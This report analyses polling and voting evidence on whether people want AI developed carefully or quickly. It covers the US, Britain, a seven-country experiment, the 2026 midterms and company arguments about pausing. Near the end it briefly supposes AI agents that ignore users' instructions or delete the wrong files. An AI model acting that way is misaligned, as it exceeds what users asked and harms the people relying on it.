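Women are more cautious about AI than men in the polls that compare them. A December 2025 Fox News poll that asked people to choose between care and speed found this difference, and also found that mothers were more cautious than fathers. Two months later, 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Pew interviewed more than 2,000 people of each sex, so the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 3 points.

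Most of the remaining difference between men and women is in the share who said AI was moving at about the right pace, which was 23% of men and 14% of women. Few in either group said it was moving too slowly (3% of men and 1% of women).

More women than men are Democrats, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in caution between women and men. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 sample, 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were women. With that mix, even a party gap as wide as AP-NORC's 22 points would make women only about 3 points more cautious than men.

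A lack of experience with AI doesn't explain women's greater caution either. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew they had used a chatbot. By 2026 the shares who used one were nearly equal, at 50% and 47%, although more men did so every day (27%, compared with 20% of women). Yet only 17% of women expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, compared with 29% of men. If women were cautious mainly because the technology was unfamiliar, more of them should have come to share men's view as they started using it.

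### People who use AI

Heavier users view AI more favorably, but most still want it controlled. Annenberg's June–July survey defined heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users as those who had used it between once and a few times.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a negative effect on the US | Government has done too little | About the right amount | Too much |
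|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (253 people) | 54% | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light (583 people) | 40% | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy (483 people) | 29% | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users of AI were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect harm, well beyond sampling error. They were only 8 points less likely to think the government had done too little, which is within the margin of error of about 10 points for that gap. Evidently many people like using AI and also want more rules for it. Heavy users were, if anything, less likely than non-users to think the government had done too much.

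People who dislike AI avoid it, so lower fear among users doesn't necessarily mean that using AI makes people less afraid. Annenberg's two surveys suggest that some of this sorting happened during 2026. The share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, and non-users became more pessimistic while heavy users became more hopeful, even though opinion in the whole sample barely changed. This could happen if disappointed users stopped using AI and so joined the non-users. However, the changes within each group are small enough to be chance.

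Heavy chatbot use also seems to be a poor guide to views on AI's speed when other groups are compared. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those 65 and over used chatbots, yet the two groups gave nearly the same answers on pace. Democrats and Republicans used chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 49%), so use can't explain the gap between the parties. Asian Americans used chatbots more than any other racial or ethnic group in Pew's survey, at 70%, and were the only group in which more people expected AI to help them personally than to harm them. Yet about six in ten or more said AI was advancing too quickly.

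Fox found in December 2025 that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and that the share who were extremely or very worried about it had also been growing. These trends cover voters as a whole, so they don't show whether the new users were the ones worrying. But they give companies little reason to expect public caution to fade as more people try their products.

### AI researchers

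People who work on AI expect more good from it than the public does. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 1,000 people living in the United States who had published work on AI, along with more than 5,000 other adults, and it published the comparison in 2025. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were significantly more optimistic, particularly about medical care, the economy and education.

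Researchers could expect great benefits from AI and still want to take time over it. Heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey were more hopeful than people who used AI less, yet most of them thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Researchers are also a self-selected group, since few people would spend a career on a technology they expected to do harm.

In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners from universities and industry, along with 212 members of the public. They recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, so the results can't give precise estimates for American researchers or the American public.

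One of their questions does touch on the choice between care and speed. It was about whether companies should be able to train AI on public material without copyright holders' explicit consent. Finding and paying those holders takes time and money, so a consent rule would slow developers down. The public opposed training without consent by 90% to 4%, and practitioners opposed it by a narrower 64% to 31%.

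Practitioners were about eight times as likely as the public to accept the shortcut, though most of them also rejected it. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, because faster development can bring practitioners higher pay or promotion, while many other people fear for their jobs. However, the question is an imperfect measure of views on safety. A researcher who considers copyright law a nuisance might still insist on months of testing before a powerful model is released, and a novelist who objects to unpaid use of her books might have no view on testing.

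## What people in other countries say

British adults judge the pace of AI almost exactly as Americans do. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights commissioned a YouGov survey in December 2025 for *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI. In the weighted sample of 2,774, 65% said AI was developing too fast and 2% said too slowly. Two months later, Pew found 63% and 2% among Americans.

People outside the United States are therefore also concerned about the pace of AI development. It is harder to tell whether they would also choose care over speed, because most international surveys measure trust or worry instead.

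### Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, surveyed 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% agreed AI products should stay off the market until they are "proved to be safe", even if that delays their release. Parker, who works at the institute, uses the result to argue for stricter binding rules.

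Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, which may have raised the 89%. But only 38% agreed with another statement in the survey, that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules. At least 51% must therefore have agreed with the safety statement but not with this one, so they weren't agreeing with everything. The safety statement was also about releasing products, so someone could want a chatbot tested before it goes on sale and still not object to a company developing the next one quickly.

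The result was much closer when people were asked to choose directly between responsibility and speed. In July 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, published a British poll titled *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*. In that poll, 43% wanted to move responsibly on AI at the expense of speed, while 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. In a sample of 1,000, a 4-point lead would be within sampling error.

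ITIF's question, at least as its summary gives it, favored speed more than most American ones did, because it attached a drawback to the careful option and none to the fast one. Even so, the word "responsibly" makes the careful option more appealing, and Fox News found only about 2 in 10 American voters choosing speed when its question mentioned staying ahead of China. The British may worry more about being left behind, or opinion may have shifted further toward caution between 2024 and Fox's poll in December 2025. ITIF's 39% is also very close to the 38% in the Ada Lovelace survey, although the two sponsors lean in opposite directions. Around 4 in 10 people in Britain seem to care enough about keeping up to accept less caution.

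*UK Compass* included six questions that set safety against economic opportunity. Respondents favoured protection by between three to one and seven to one on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright and child safety. They were almost evenly divided on digital identity and on sharing health service data with technology companies, where the gap was 7 points. The report's summary says the public chose safety "every time", which overstates the last two results. People may be more willing to give up some protection when they can picture the benefit, such as better health care.

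The report also combines answers to two different questions when it describes British demand for regulation as rising for years, from 62% to 72% and then to 89%. The first two figures are the shares who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The 72% comes from Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), which describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. The rise from 62% is evidence of a change because the question was the same. The 89% is the share who supported delaying products until they are proved safe, so it doesn't extend the trend.

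### An experiment in seven countries

The best comparison between countries comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). The two political scientists ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between packages of features and researchers use those choices to estimate how much each feature matters. The polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

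Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and had to pick one from each pair. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. A computer set these features at random. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short description of the benefits and risks of AI in that field, which gave "innovation" a more concrete meaning than it has in many polls.

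Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% against 44%. Those figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. That implies the safety proposal won about 61% of the remaining pairs (0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.61 ≈ 0.56).

The 61% to 39% split is still much closer than the 77% to 23% Harris found for care over speed in the United States. Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because respondents were also weighing who would write the rules and where they would apply, so some chose an innovation proposal for its other features. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, so careless answers probably narrowed the gap too. Respondents were also choosing what regulation should be for, while Harris asked how companies should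 develop AI.

The table compares the countries. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly respondents agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives the unweighted share of each country's respondents who were in that country's high-income band.

| Country | Country's income level | Average support for regulation | Preference for safety over innovation | High-income respondents |
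|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High | 5.54 | Among the strongest | 14% |
| Germany | High | 5.30 | Among the strongest | 13% |
| United States | High | 5.40 | Among the strongest | 13% |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker | 28% |
| South Africa | Upper-middle | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker | 25% |
| India | Lower-middle | 4.77 | Modest | 48% |
| China | Upper-middle | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | 35% |

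Americans are therefore at the cautious end, along with the British and Germans. Germany is the only EU country in the experiment, so its result can't represent the whole bloc.

The paper's claim that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety is a little too strong. Chinese respondents leaned that way, but with a *p*-value of 0.072. This means that if they had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. India's result, reported in the supplement, also falls just short of that threshold. Both results meet it without weighting, so a mild preference for safety is likely in both countries, but a strong one is not.

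Supporters of speed argue that China won't slow down if the United States does. The experiment gives little reason to expect the Chinese public to demand a slowdown, though it doesn't show that they demand speed either. Any agreement to slow AI would need China and the United States most, but Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules.

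Left-right ideology made little difference to any of these choices. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly.

### What surveys of trust and worry can show

International surveys that cover more countries seldom address the choice between safety and speed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, brings together several of them, including the Ipsos AI Monitor, Pew's research and a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Majorities in most countries say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. North Americans and Europeans expect less from the technology and are more sceptical.

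Southeast Asians who trust their government to regulate AI may be optimistic because they expect rules, and might object if the government dropped them. Their optimism doesn't necessarily mean they want AI developed faster. Heavy AI users in the United States are also hopeful, and most of them still want more regulation.

Asking people whether they support regulation is also a poor substitute for asking them about speed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, China had the highest average support for regulating AI but one of the two weakest preferences for safety over innovation. Based on the first result alone, China would seem to be among the most cautious countries. Regulation can also be used to promote an industry, and respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the middle of the scale.

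Worry about AI is also a poor guide to whether a person would rather have the technology sooner or later. The Ipsos AI Monitor of June 2026 covered 32 countries, and its New Zealand edition, *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), reports that people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited (56%). The same limitation applies to Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which found that caution and concern were more common than outright excitement, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll*.

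These surveys are more useful for following opinion over time, though accounts of the trend differ. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) says the share of people nervous about AI products had increased to 52% worldwide. A few months later, Ipsos itself concluded that attitudes had hardly moved since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT. Both can be right if the recent increase was small. Neither suggests that people have become relaxed about AI as they have got used to it.

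In Russia, the polling firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified. Those figures add up to 59%, although the article says "more than 60%". Another 31% thought the fears were exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to say.

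The Russian question is better than an agree-disagree item because it offered both views. In June, 84% of American voters had agreed with the AI Policy Institute's one-sided statement about losing control of AI, but the two questions were worded too differently to show which public is more afraid. The Russian result also doesn't show that most Russians want AI slowed down, because a Russian who thinks the fears are justified might want his own country to hurry so that others don't control the technology first.

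Russians over 60 were more likely to think the fears justified (68%) than those aged 18 to 29 (49%). *UK Compass* also found more concern among people aged 55 and over (78%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (63%). American polls of online volunteers show the same pattern, while those with random samples mostly don't. But Ipsos's finding about nervous young people also comes from an international survey conducted largely online, so how pollsters recruit can't fully explain the difference.

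### Are richer countries more wary?

In the experiment, people in the three high-income countries had the strongest preferences for safety, and people in the four poorer countries had weaker ones. This supports a version of what commentators often say, that people in rich countries are wary of AI while people in emerging economies welcome it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

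Income doesn't explain all the differences between countries, however. China is richer than India but no more inclined towards safety, and it is in the same World Bank income group as Brazil and South Africa, where people more clearly preferred safety. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, yet Stanford HAI groups it with Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as optimistic about AI. The experiment covered only seven countries, so it is also hard to separate the effect of a country's wealth from that of its politics, AI industry or recent economic growth.

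A more serious objection is that the surveys may not reach ordinary people in poorer countries. Online panels there tend to attract educated people in cities, who may have more to gain from AI than farm workers. Using such panels is normal practice. For example, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online for Google in 21 countries, including India and Brazil.

In the experiment's Indian sample, only 5% of respondents had a low level of education, while 58% had a high one. To correct this, Dynata gave some respondents more than 17 times the average weight. The weights varied so much that, by a standard approximation for the design effect, the 2,060 Indian interviews carried about as much information as 300 randomly sampled ones. South Africa's sample was about as badly affected. Britain's also had too few people with little education, so the problem isn't limited to poorer countries.

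If having too many educated respondents had hidden a stronger preference for safety, giving more weight to people with less education should have revealed it. Instead, the preference for safety was similar or slightly larger without the weights. This is some evidence against the objection, but not enough to dismiss it. People with little schooling who join online survey panels may have more in common with other internet users than with neighbours who are rarely online. And the weights accounted for age, gender and education, but not for income or whether people lived in cities.

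Income could affect how strongly people prefer safety. Across all seven countries, the gap between safety and innovation was about 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these advantages. India and China had the largest shares of high-income respondents and the weakest preferences for safety.

But a rough calculation suggests this explains little of the difference between countries. India's share of high-income respondents was about 35 points above Britain's. Even if all the extra respondents were in the elite group, they would shrink India's gap by only about 3 points (0.35 × 8.5), and the average gap across the seven countries was 12. Careless answers might also have weakened the Indian result, since 53% of Indian respondents failed the attention check. They explain the Chinese result less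 easily, because only 31% failed there, a smaller share than in Britain, Germany or the United States.

Samples of this kind can also distort opinion in the other direction. People with more education and higher incomes were more likely to say that AI requires regulation, so a panel full of them would overstate support for regulation in a poorer country. It would also overstate caution if support for regulation were used to measure it. In-person interviews with random households in India or Brazil, with a question that made people choose between safer AI and faster AI, would test the claim about rich and poor countries much better than another large online poll.

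## Whether voters and users act on the preference

A sceptic can say that telling a pollster AI should slow down means little, because the answer commits the respondent to nothing. Americans' behaviour seems to support this. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center, and most voters choose candidates for reasons other than AI. The sceptic argues that people who really feared the pace of AI would use less of it and vote out the politicians who encourage it.

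The argument about voting concerns salience, or how much an issue counts when people vote or buy. Someone can firmly prefer careful development and never choose a candidate because of it. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, gave pollsters a good opportunity to measure the salience of AI.

### What midterm voters said

The NBC News exit poll asked voters how much various issues mattered to their vote for Congress. AI and data centres (the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI) were crucial for 23% and a major factor for another 33% (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). The combined 56% is a lot for such a new issue, but 90% gave one of those two answers for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked higher, at 74% and 73%.

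Other news organisations published similar results, but these may not be independent. According to CBS News (2025), the research company SSRS polled voters that year jointly for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If they kept the arrangement in 2026, several of the matching figures come from the same interviews.

Accounts of the results also describe the issue differently. Lundry calls it "AI and data centers", CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls it "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. A voter afraid of losing her job to AI would have reason to call the issue crucial under Lundry's description, but much less reason if the question was only about data centres.

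Very few voters pick data centres when they have to choose a single issue. Lundry reports that 3% of the 1,952 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm TrueDot in late October named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, ranking the issue 14th of 15. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes too far in saying that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were "a top issue", because those voters rated each issue separately and could call all of them major.

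OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and needs more data centres, so it would benefit if politicians thought the issue would lose them few votes. But a sponsor with the opposite interest got a similar result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had tried to defeat. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, yet AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about.

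An election-eve Reuters/Ipsos poll falls between these results. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 42% of registered voters considered limiting data centre construction very important or the most important issue.

| What voters had to do | Poll | AI or data centres | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how much each issue affected their vote | NBC exit poll | 56% crucial or major | 89% for the cost of living |
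| Rate how important an issue was | Reuters/Ipsos, election eve | 42% very or most important | 38% for keeping transgender women and girls out of women's sports |
| Name the most important issue | TrueDot, October | 3% | – |

The same voters could produce all three results. Someone who ranks AI fourth among her reasons for choosing a candidate would be in the 56% but not the 3%.

TrueDot also ran a split-ballot experiment. It asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Counting everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. The margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points before weighting, so chance can't explain the 24-point gap. Evidently,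 many people will say an issue influenced them if they are asked how much it did, without first being asked whether it did. If the exit poll also didn't first let voters say that an issue had played no part, its 56% probably overstates how many votes the issue influenced.

### Electricity bills, land and AI itself

On the same day, voters in several states decided local measures about data centres. The decisions were binding in many places, so they are less open to the objection that people may not act on what they tell pollsters. Lundry found that the side favouring restrictions won 46 of 47 measures, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) gives a smaller count, 40 of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly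 collapsed months before.

Some of these voters probably expected that restricting data centres would leave their town with less money, a sacrifice that answering a poll doesn't require. Earlier in the year, CBS found that more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than thought it would be bad.

It is much less clear that they were voting against fast AI development. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harm from AI, 15% said strain on the power grid and 13% said water use. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when another survey had people explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and 10% utility costs. Bills came up less often in the second survey, perhaps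 because people think of them more readily when a pollster suggests them. In both surveys, only about one person in seven was mainly concerned with AI itself.

If that proportion held for the 56% in the exit poll who called the issue crucial or major, about 8% of voters would have been thinking mainly of AI. The true share is probably higher, because the exit poll apparently mentioned AI as well as data centres. Someone worried about jobs or chatbots could therefore rate the issue crucial or major without having a view on data centres.

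Opposition also depends on where the data centre would go. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which 40% of New Jersey voters supported data centres nationally and 40% opposed them. Opposition rose to 52% for data centres in their own state and 65% for those in their own town. A data centre in another state contributes just as much to AI development as one nearby, so the 25-point rise must come from local concerns such as noise, land and power. People who oppose data centres everywhere could be objecting to AI, to the national demand for electricity or to both.

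CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good, a majority, opposed having a data centre in their community, while voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Party may explain part of this difference, since Democrats are more negative about both AI and data centres. But Republicans are about evenly divided on whether AI is good for society, and 62% of them in the CBS poll opposed a local data centre, so many people who think well of AI evidently don't want a data centre nearby.

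Lundry concludes that this was an affordability election and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes voters as fighting back against "tech oligarchs". The TrueDot survey gives some support to both, because 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote and 23% said that the data centres themselves had. Wanting more say over technology companies is closer to wanting careful AI than objecting to electricity bills is, but someone could want more say and have no opinion about speed.

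The local results also differ from the polls on AI, in which requirements such as safety tests are more popular than bans. On the local ballots, outright bans on data centres of any size averaged 78% support, while five measures that only created a procedure, such as a citywide vote on large developments, averaged 51%. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The procedural measures never mentioned data centres, so some voters may not have made the connection, and five measures are too few to prove much. Still, AI testing requirements that do well in polls may not do as well on a ballot.

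### Whether the issue decided any races

Candidates who campaigned against data centres won some prominent races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centre construction and beat Governor Greg Abbott. Nazzaro and Frazin write that voters rejected candidates backed by the industry. Truthout reports that Husted had the support of Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of the technology company Oracle. A political committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, which had their own aims, also spent $55 million against Brown.

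Bores is an example on the other side, since the AI industry made him one of its main targets and he lost. No one appears to have published a complete record of how AI-funded committees fared, and even that would be hard to interpret. Committees often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, so a high success rate wouldn't show that voters approved of the committees' views, or even knew about them.

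The results in Ohio and Texas are also hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on President Trump, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 48% of people voting saw their ballot as a vote against him. The Democrats did not have a clear advantage on AI either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September found slightly more voters trusting Republicans than Democrats to handle it.

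In a survey described by Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because Democrats dislike data centres more. But it can't rule out that people who had already turned against Trump then turned against an industry he supports.

The best evidence that voters don't act on the preference is that most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS. Party or some other issue mattered more to them. But a small number of voters can decide a close race. If 3% of voters had switched from Husted to Brown because of data centres, the margin would have moved by 6 points, more than Brown won by. TrueDot's 3% is not evidence that this many switched, because most people who cared that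 much about the issue may already have been Democrats.

Politicians seem to have taken the threat seriously. A Republican Senate campaign memo called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Abbott had said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he announced that the state would stop issuing new data centre permits. When candidates change position like this, an issue can affect policy without showing up clearly in the election results, because the candidates differ less on it.

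### Why people use what they want slowed

By its own count, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026, presumably including people who ask only one question a week. But that figure and the rise in chatbot use among Americans show clearly that AI products are popular.

Using ChatGPT doesn't show that a person wants AI developed quickly. If one user gave it up, that person would lose a useful tool, while OpenAI would lose less than a billionth of its users and release its next model on the same day. A rule that applied to every company could slow development, so a person can consistently support such a rule and keep using ChatGPT until the rule takes effect. Similarly, a driver can want a lower speed limit on a motorway and keep up with the traffic until the limit changes.

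This only partly explains why people keep using AI. A single vote almost never decides an election either, yet millions of people vote because they care about the result, and some people boycott products on principle. If most users were deeply afraid of AI, more of them would probably have given it up as a gesture. A few may have, since the share of non-users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys rose slightly during 2026.

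People can also like the AI they have and fear what comes next. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Asked about themselves, 50% said AI was good for them and 49% said it was bad (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, carrying ABC's report).

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two majorities may overlap by as little as 7 points. In that case, only 7% of people thought AI was good for them and bad for society, and everyone else gave the same answer to both questions. The real share is probably larger, but the published totals don't show by how much.

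In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, the highest share of any age group. In Pew's survey, 66% of that age group used chatbots. If the two figures describe the same population, at least 31% of young adults both use chatbots and think AI is bad for society. This overlap fits Annenberg's finding that most heavy users wanted more regulation.

The top concerns in the ABC poll were mostly risks that people's own use of AI does little to cause or prevent. For example, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

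*The Washington Post* interviewed a 33-year-old woman in Farmington, Missouri, for its story on the poll. She found AI very useful in a legal dispute over housing, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, which retells her story. But she had also mistaken AI-made videos for real ones and felt deceived, and she didn't want her two children to use AI in place of human contact.

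Widespread use of AI shows that people would lose something if a rule took away the tools they already have. That is a good argument against banning existing AI, though few Americans want such a ban. It is a much weaker argument against slower development, because people could keep today's chatbots while companies took longer to build the next ones.

### Behaviour that would be better evidence

The midterms and the number of chatbot users are both poor tests of the preference for careful AI. The ballot measures were about buildings, and a user's choice has no effect on how fast companies work. Better evidence would come from people making a decision that could slow AI and would also require them to give something up.

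A statewide vote on requiring independent safety tests for new AI models would come close to testing whether voters act on their preference for safety over speed, especially if opponents had campaigned on the treatments or jobs the tests might delay. A large majority for the tests would then show that voters still preferred safety after a campaign about those delays. A defeat would suggest that polls had overstated the preference, unless voters were rejecting some other part of the measure.

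Primary elections would also provide useful evidence, because party loyalty can't decide a contest between members of the same party. If candidates who promised slower AI regularly beat similar rivals who didn't, the issue would clearly be changing votes. For general elections, researchers could compare candidates such as Brown with other Democrats on the same ballots. If Brown did no better than Democrats who said nothing about data centres, his advertisements on the subject probably won him few extra votes.

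Customers switching AI companies over safety would also be evidence, provided the safer product wasn't also better in other ways. An AI company could test whether its own subscribers will wait for a safer product by letting them choose between getting a new model immediately and getting the same model three months later, after outside experts had tested it. If most of those who tell pollsters they want AI developed carefully took the model on the first day, that would count against their willingness to wait. It would count less against their support for a rule requiring the delay, because many people will accept a delay only if everyone else has to wait too.

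## Whether caution is bad for an AI company's business

If one AI company holds back a model for more testing, its rivals can keep selling theirs, and the delay may do little except lose the company customers. Customers who would wait for a safer product only if everyone else did have much the same problem. Executives who make this argument often agree with the public that AI should be developed carefully, but they doubt that one company can afford to do so alone.

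### The argument against waiting alone

Customers tend to buy the most capable product, and that revenue pays for the computing power a company needs to train its next model. A company that holds a model back therefore loses sales now and falls further behind later. On this argument, less careful companies end up leading the field, so the delay makes nobody safer.

Anthropic adopted a version of this reasoning when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it follows to manage catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions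 to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost. He objected to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow development without help from regulators.

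Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Lost sales alone don't support the claim about safety. The company that pauses also has to be more careful than the ones that overtake it, and the pause has to last long enough for it to lose its place. Most companies would like to believe they are the more careful ones. Even then, a pause might slow rivals a little, since a company that no longer fears being overtaken by Anthropic has less reason to hurry.

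The financial part of the argument is easier to check, because Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* says that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, once all the computing capacity it has ordered is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At that rate, the SpaceXAI bill would take more than half of Anthropic's revenue, and it would stay the same if customers left.

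Anthropic could still survive a delay. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay SpaceXAI for about three and a half years. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting charges, mostly because the notes it had issued to raise money rose in value. A company also keeps selling its old models while it postpones a new one.

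Shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to hurry either. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that public shareholders will have no say in how the founders run the company. Investors can still pay less for the shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some might, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Any discount can't have been very large, since estimates in October valued the company at up to $2 trillion.

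If AI speeds up AI research, a company might recover from a two-month delay but not from a two-year one, because a small lead could grow into a large one. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plans to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### Zuckerberg's case that caution pays

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has also worried about falling behind. Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg prefers "misspending a couple of hundred billion"* reports that he would rather waste an enormous sum than let Meta lose the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. But in September 2026 he argued that safety and commercial success go together.

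Shortly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies coordinate a slowdown, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that they didn't need to. He predicted that trust and alignment, meaning that an AI system does what its users intend, would become "the most important capabilities that will differentiate agents and models" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Zuckerberg said users would avoid agents that ignored their instructions, and companies would be liable for harm their systems caused. Each company therefore had the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, he argued (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*).

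Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also thinks market pressure will hold companies accountable. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he saw less need for new regulation or a slowdown, and that Zuckerberg agreed.

Their argument works best for harm that customers notice. Someone whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will probably try another company's agent. But if a model helps a criminal design a weapon, most of the victims won't be the company's customers, and some paying customers might even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Customers also can't see whether a company spent three weeks or three months testing for a rare disaster.

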